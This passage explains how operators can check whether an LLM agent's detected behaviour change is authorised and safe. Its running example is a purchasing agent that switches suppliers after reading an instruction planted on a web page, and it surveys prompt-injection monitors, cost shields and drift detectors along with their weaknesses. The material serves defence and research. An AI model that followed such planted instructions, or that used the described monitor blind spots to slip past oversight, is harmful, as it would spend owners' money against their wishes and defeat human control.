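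Small approved updates can also add up to a large change. If the owner accepts five updates and each raises the normal share of orders by five percentage points, the anchor moves from 5% to 30%, though no single step looks large. To catch this, the owner can keep the first anchor and compare every proposed update with both it and the current one.

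## What can show that a detected change is authorised and safe?

A reviewer who has to decide whether to accept a change needs more than an alarm, so an operator should treat the alarm as a request for three further kinds of evidence:

- authority: whether the people responsible for the agent permit this action for this purpose
- cause: what in the agent's context led to the change
- consequence: what the action could do, and whether anyone could undo it

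Suppose an alarm goes off at step 120 of the purchasing agent's episode. Until then, the agent has bought all its bolts from the usual supplier, but it is now about to order 200 from a second firm for £90. It may have found a real price rise, or it may have read the planted instruction for automated buyers to switch.

### Authority

The owner can start with the agent's permissions, checking whether the second firm is on the approved list, whether the agent may choose between approved firms without asking, and whether £90 is within its spending limit. Shavit's audit worked out such limits afresh from each request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* instead proposes a standing record, called an Intent Profile, that applies to everything the agent does.

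A language model writes the profile from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies override the role, and the role overrides the configuration. The profile states the agent's purpose, the kinds of task it may do, the data it may use, the tools it may use and under what conditions, and what it must never do. The user's request grants no permissions, so an agent can do what a user asked and still violate its profile. It can also violate the profile by misusing a permitted tool. For instance, the purchasing agent may email suppliers but may not offer them the workshop's customer list.

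The paper compares four monitors on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks that Shavit also used. All four use GPT-4o, now an old model, and receive the user's request, the tool calls and their outputs, the changes to the environment and the final answer. One monitor receives only this, one also receives the agent's raw configuration, and one also receives the Intent Profile. The fourth, AlignmentCheck, is an existing open-source monitor that checks the agent's actions against the user's request.

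Of the 10,536 runs, 2,480 contained a successful attack, 7,959 a failed attack, and 97 no attack. AgentDojo's own programs checked what the agent had done and changed to determine whether an attack had succeeded. The last two columns of the table use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Monitor | AUROC | Successful attacks detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 84.3% | 70.1% | 65.3% |
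| Run and raw configuration | 89.7% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| Run and Intent Profile | 94.9% | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 90.9% | 91.2% | 95.9% |

The Intent Profile raised the AUROC by 10.6 points over the monitor given only the run. About half of this gain came from the raw configuration, and the rest came from organising the information into a profile. In this test the profile also contained rules about which tool outputs to trust and where a call's arguments may come from. These rules are aimed at injected instructions, so some of the gain may come from them rather than from the description of the agent's purpose.

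The table implies that the profile-based monitor, at the fixed threshold, raised false alarms on about 9% of runs without a successful attack, and AlignmentCheck on about 1%. If only 1 in 1,000 runs contained a successful attack, about 1% of the profile-based monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with 7% of AlignmentCheck's. The paper reports that the profile-based monitor does better at most thresholds, including strict ones, so an operator could probably reduce its false alarms by raising the threshold.

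The experiment provides little evidence about useful learning. Nearly 99% of the runs that counted as acceptable were failed attacks. Even if the profile-based monitor had flagged all 97 runs without an attack, its false-alarm rate would have risen by only 1.2 percentage points. The paper describes no test in which an agent finds an unfamiliar but legitimate way to do its job. An Intent Profile might handle such a case better than a behavioural baseline, because it describes purposes and limits instead of the usual sequence of actions, but this needs testing.

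In the workshop, the second firm is on the approved list, the agent may choose between approved firms, and the price is within its limit. The order therefore passes the authority check, as it would in both bolt episodes.

### Cause

Running the agent with an empty context can show whether its context caused the switch. To find which part did, the operator can run a counterfactual check, which compares what the agent did with what it would have done in a slightly different context.

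1. The operator copies the agent's context as it was just before the switch, along with the state of any tools.
2. The operator makes several versions of the copy. One is unchanged, one lacks the suspect web page, and one has an ordinary supplier's page in its place.
3. The same model chooses its next action from each version many times, in a sandbox that sends no real orders.
4. The operator compares how often the agent switches suppliers in each version.

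If $C$ is the full context and $C'$ is an edited one, the effect of the edit on action $a$ is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s,C)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s,C').$$

The repetitions matter because an agent's choices can vary by chance. Suppose it switches in 19 of 20 runs with the page and in 2 of 20 without it. The switching rates differ by 0.85, far more than chance would explain. With 20 runs of each version, a difference below about 0.3 could easily be noise.

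The monitor MELON uses a check of this kind. As *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes it, MELON hides the user's request and flags an attack if the agent's tool calls stay the same. If the agent makes those calls without the request, something else in its context is probably causing them.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied how a model's replies change over long coding sessions. They collected 57 real sessions from developers who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. At chosen points, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy. The original session continued unchanged, so one question could not influence the answers to later ones.

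One of the questions was about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might name Python. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner, without knowing which context had produced the reply. As a control, Ding and colleagues replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same number of characters and turns. They defined drift as the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

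In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. The drift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards.

The filler shows that length alone does not explain the drift, but not which part of the session causes it. When Ding and colleagues used shuffled text from the real session, or text from an unrelated one, the model's manner changed by a similar amount. Real coding work seems to have this effect whatever happens in the particular session, so a comparison with filler alone could have led them to the wrong cause. The check on the purchasing agent includes an ordinary supplier's page for the same reason. If that page also makes the agent switch, the planted line may not be the cause.

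Ding and colleagues define persona drift as a change in manner, so it does not measure danger. For example, a coding agent that says it likes Python is not a threat. When the models continued the same coding task, the contexts that produced drift improved the accuracy of their tool calls, probably because those contexts contained useful information about the task. The study therefore provides a method and a warning about controls, but no estimate of how often agents become dangerous.

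A counterfactual check can also miss a cause. The agent may have copied the planted advice into its notes, or read the same advice on two pages, so removing one page doesn't change its behaviour. The operator would then have to remove everything the agent wrote after reading the advice, or restart from an earlier copy of the agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent returns to its usual supplier when the planted line is removed. The owner then knows what caused the switch but still has to decide whether that influence is acceptable, because removing news of a real price rise would have had the same effect. The agent is allowed to change where it buys bolts because of a supplier's price, but not because of an instruction on a web page.

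### Consequence

Unlike a behavioural baseline, a limit on the effects of an agent's actions can stay valid while the agent learns. Let $\delta$ be the most the purchasing agent may spend in an episode, and let $c_i$ be the cost of its $i$-th action. The remaining budget after $t$ actions is

$$B_t=\delta-\sum_{i=1}^{t}c_i.$$

If a program outside the agent blocks every action that costs more than the remaining budget, total spending can never exceed the initial budget $\delta$. This is true whatever policy the agent follows, including while the agent explores, after it has learned which suppliers answer, and after a web page has misled it.

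The argument holds only if the program has the true cost in advance. If the £90 order also starts a monthly subscription, the program's model of the environment is wrong and spending can exceed the limit. The limit also covers only what the owner thought to count. It caps the loss from a planted instruction but doesn't stop the agent from following that instruction.

Some actions cost little at first but lead to large costs later, so a monitor may need to predict future costs. Researchers have begun to study this for agents that learn from context. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduce SCARED, a training method for agents that must learn within a cost budget. After training, the agent makes $K$ attempts at a new task and keeps its context between them. If $G(\tau_k)$ is the reward from attempt $k$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ is its cost, the aim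 is

$$\max\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[G_c(\tau_k)]\le\delta\ \text{ for every } k.$$

During training, SCARED subtracts a penalty for each attempt whose expected cost exceeds the budget, and it increases the penalty while the worst attempt remains over budget. The agent also receives the budget as an input, so an operator can change the budget later without retraining.

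Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED on five simulated tasks. In the first, the agent looks for a hidden goal on a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles, and each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. Two others are continuous versions of this task with robots, and in the last two, robots have to move at speeds that were not used in training. In the three navigation tasks, obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during training but near the edges in the test.

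In all five simulations, rewards rose and costs fell as the context grew. Larger budgets led to higher rewards, and nearly all attempts stayed within the budget. Moeini and colleagues also prove that if their training procedure settles on a policy, that policy meets the budget and achieves the highest reward possible within it. The proof assumes that an optimal policy within the budget exists and that the optimisation problem meets certain technical conditions. It does not show that a neural network will reach such a policy. The budget also applies to expected cost, so a single attempt can still exceed it.

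These agents learn where the obstacles are by stepping on them. That is tolerable if each mistake uses 1 unit of a cost budget of 10, but not if the first mistake is a payment to a fraudster. Moeini and colleagues note that the method needs a cost signal and a suitable budget, and that hazards missing from the model remain a risk.

SCARED shapes the policy in advance but doesn't check individual actions. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check, called a shield, to an agent trained with SCARED. Several learned models predict the total cost from a given action to the end of the attempt, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q(a)$. When the possible actions form a fixed list, it gives each one the weight

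$$w(a)=\pi_\theta(a)\,\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\;\hat Q(a)-B_t)\big)$$

and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. An action that fits the remaining budget keeps its full weight, and an action that seems too expensive becomes less likely.

Suppose the remaining budget is 2, and the policy chooses between an action with a predicted cost of 1.5 (probability 30%) and one with a predicted cost of 4 (probability 70%). The shield lowers the expensive action's probability to 24%, but doesn't block it. The result also depends on the unit of cost. If these numbers are in hundreds of pounds and the operator enters them in pounds instead, the expensive action's probability falls almost to zero.

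Kwon and colleagues tested the shield in the same five simulated environments:

| Environment | Average cost without shield | Average cost with shield | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1.66 | 0.87 | Rose from 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Point robot, from the third attempt | 4.0 | 2.99 | Higher in early attempts |
| Car robot, from the second attempt | 2.95 | 2.37 | Higher in early attempts |
| Ant robot | 1.34 | 0.34 | Rose from 248 to 324 |
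| HalfCheetah robot | 1.84 | 0.35 | Fell from 253 to 154 |

The shield lowered costs once the agent had some experience, but it raised them at the start for the point and car robots. Kwon and colleagues say they aim to keep the average cost over all attempts within the budget, so low-cost later attempts can offset high-cost early ones. This is weaker than SCARED's requirement, which applies to every attempt. The shielded agents exceeded their budgets mainly when those budgets were close to zero, as an operator would want them to be for serious harm.

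The theory behind the shield covers one step at a time. Let $b_t=B_t-\hat Q(a_t)$ be the margin of the chosen action, and let $b_{t+1}$ be the best margin available at the next step. Then

$$b_{t+1}\ge b_t-\Delta_t-L\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the predicted cost was too low over that step, $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in predicting the next state, and $L$ limits how quickly the predicted cost can change with the state. If these errors are small, an affordable action leaves the agent with another nearly affordable one. Kwon and colleagues state that this does not guarantee safety over a whole run, since the shield can still let an unaffordable action through. Neither study tested LLM agents.

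### Small departures that add up

A monitor can add up departures from a task that are each small enough to ignore. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents whose individual steps look reasonable although the run as a whole has become a different task. For example, an agent that should correct one setting might go on to review the whole configuration.

Their monitor, RGE, uses a language model to list what the task requires. At each step, the model answers fixed questions about whether the action fits the agent's role, serves the goal and has support in the evidence so far. Set formulas turn these answers into three deviations, $r_t$, $g_t$ and $e_t$, each between 0 and 1, and combine them:

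$$u_t=0.34\,r_t+0.33\,g_t+0.33\,e_t+0.25\,\phi_t,\qquad s_t=0.85\,s_{t-1}+u_t.$$

The term $\phi_t$ is positive only if all three deviations exceed 0.40. The total $s_t$ gives progressively less weight to older steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds 0.65. A steady deviation of $u$ brings $s_t$ close to $u/0.15$, so any steady deviation above about 0.10 eventually triggers an alarm.

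This makes the monitor sensitive to slow drift, but it may also flag useful learning. Suppose every step is "mildly unusual" for the role, has implied rather than explicit support, and shifts the work slightly without completing any part of the task. With the published settings, $u_t$ is about 0.15 and the monitor raises an alarm at the seventh step. An agent trying a new, legitimate method could produce the same sequence.

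He et al. tested RGE on 248 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which covered computer use, financial analysis and clinical database queries and averaged eight steps. With either of the two larger language models as its parser, RGE's F1 score for drift was above 93% in all three areas, and it left at least 95.8% of acceptable runs unflagged. The 95.8% figure is consistent with one false alarm in 24 runs, a sample so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Runs counted as acceptable only if they had no unnecessary side effects or extra steps, so they were tidier than the work of an agent that is still learning.

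RGE did much worse on runs that only appeared to make progress, relied on weak evidence or continued after the task was complete. Its F1 scores for these ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. It did best on computer use, where the screen usually shows when a task is finished. In financial and clinical work, it was often unclear from the log whether repeated checks of the same evidence were careful or pointless.

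He and colleagues also compared RGE's three measures with nine measures that score single steps. The best single-step measure had an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 73.5%, while RGE's three measures together exceeded 97%. But the comparison is uneven, because the single-step test labelled every step of a drifting run as bad, including early steps that matched the acceptable run, whereas the test of RGE's measures scored whole runs.

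The user can legitimately change the task. If they ask for paint as well as bolts, the monitor in RGE treats the revised request as a new task, lists its requirements again and clears its memory of progress. If the agent stops to ask for clarification or further permission, the monitor does not count this as drift.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Gathering evidence takes time, and the operator has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. Even an alarm that is probably false can justify a short delay. Holding the action is worthwhile when $pL>c$, where $p$ is the probability that the change is dangerous, $L$ is the loss if the action goes ahead and $c$ is the loss from waiting.

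Suppose 1.6% of alarms are true, as in the earlier base-rate example, and an hour's delay costs the workshop £10. If a bank transfer to a fraudster would lose £5,000, the expected loss is £80, so the owner should hold the transfer. If a mistaken order for bolts would cost £20 to return, the expected loss is 32p, so the order can go ahead while someone reviews it.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a graded response for agents in financial institutions. The monitor converts an agent's written reasoning into vectors and measures the distance $D$ between the average of recent vectors and the average of approved examples. The operator picks a threshold $\delta$ that $D$ exceeds at a known rate during normal behaviour, such as in 5% of monitoring windows.

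- If $D$ is between $\delta$ and $1.5\delta$, the agent keeps working while a person reviews a sample of its recent reasoning.
- If $D$ exceeds $1.5\delta$, or the milder flag lasts too long, the system quarantines the agent and blocks every agent that depends on its output.

Most false alarms should therefore lead to a review instead of a shutdown, provided that the operator calibrates the threshold $\delta$ correctly. In one setting, the monitor compares the average of 500 approved examples with the average of 100 recent ones. If the operator calibrates $\delta$ by splitting the 500 into two halves, each half's average is less noisy than the average of 100 recent examples, so $\delta$ is too low. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this mistake caused the monitor to flag about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents. Their corrected method draws samples of the same sizes that the monitor uses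 in operation.

With that correction, every unchanged agent stayed below $\delta$, and the system quarantined every agent with simulated drift. All the simulated drift must have been large or persistent enough to trigger quarantine, so this result doesn't show how well the thresholds handle milder or briefer changes. The monitor also relies on the agent's written reasoning, which Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge may not reflect what produced its actions. They measure the time allowed for review in days, which is too long for an agent that finishes its work in an afternoon.

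Their framework also distinguishes tools that only read information, tools whose effects someone can reverse and tools whose effects are permanent. They use these classes to rank agents by risk, but an operator can also use them to decide which actions have to wait:

| Evidence of change | Order that the workshop can cancel until the evening | Bank transfer that nobody can reverse |
|---|---|---|
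| No alarm | Send it and record it | Check the recipient and the amount first |
| Small departure | Send it and review it before the deadline | Hold it until someone has checked authority and cause |
| Large or lasting departure | Pause further orders and review recent ones | Block it and stop the agent |

The irreversible transfer needs a check even when there is no alarm, because the monitor could detect a change too late to stop it. An action can also become irreversible over time. The bolt order can be reversed at noon but not after the supplier's deadline, so the review has to finish by then.

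The £90 order passed the authority check, but the counterfactual check traced the switch to the planted line. The workshop can still cancel the order, so the owner does. The owner also restarts the agent from a copy of its context made before it read the page, because deleting only the page would leave behind any notes the agent had based on it.
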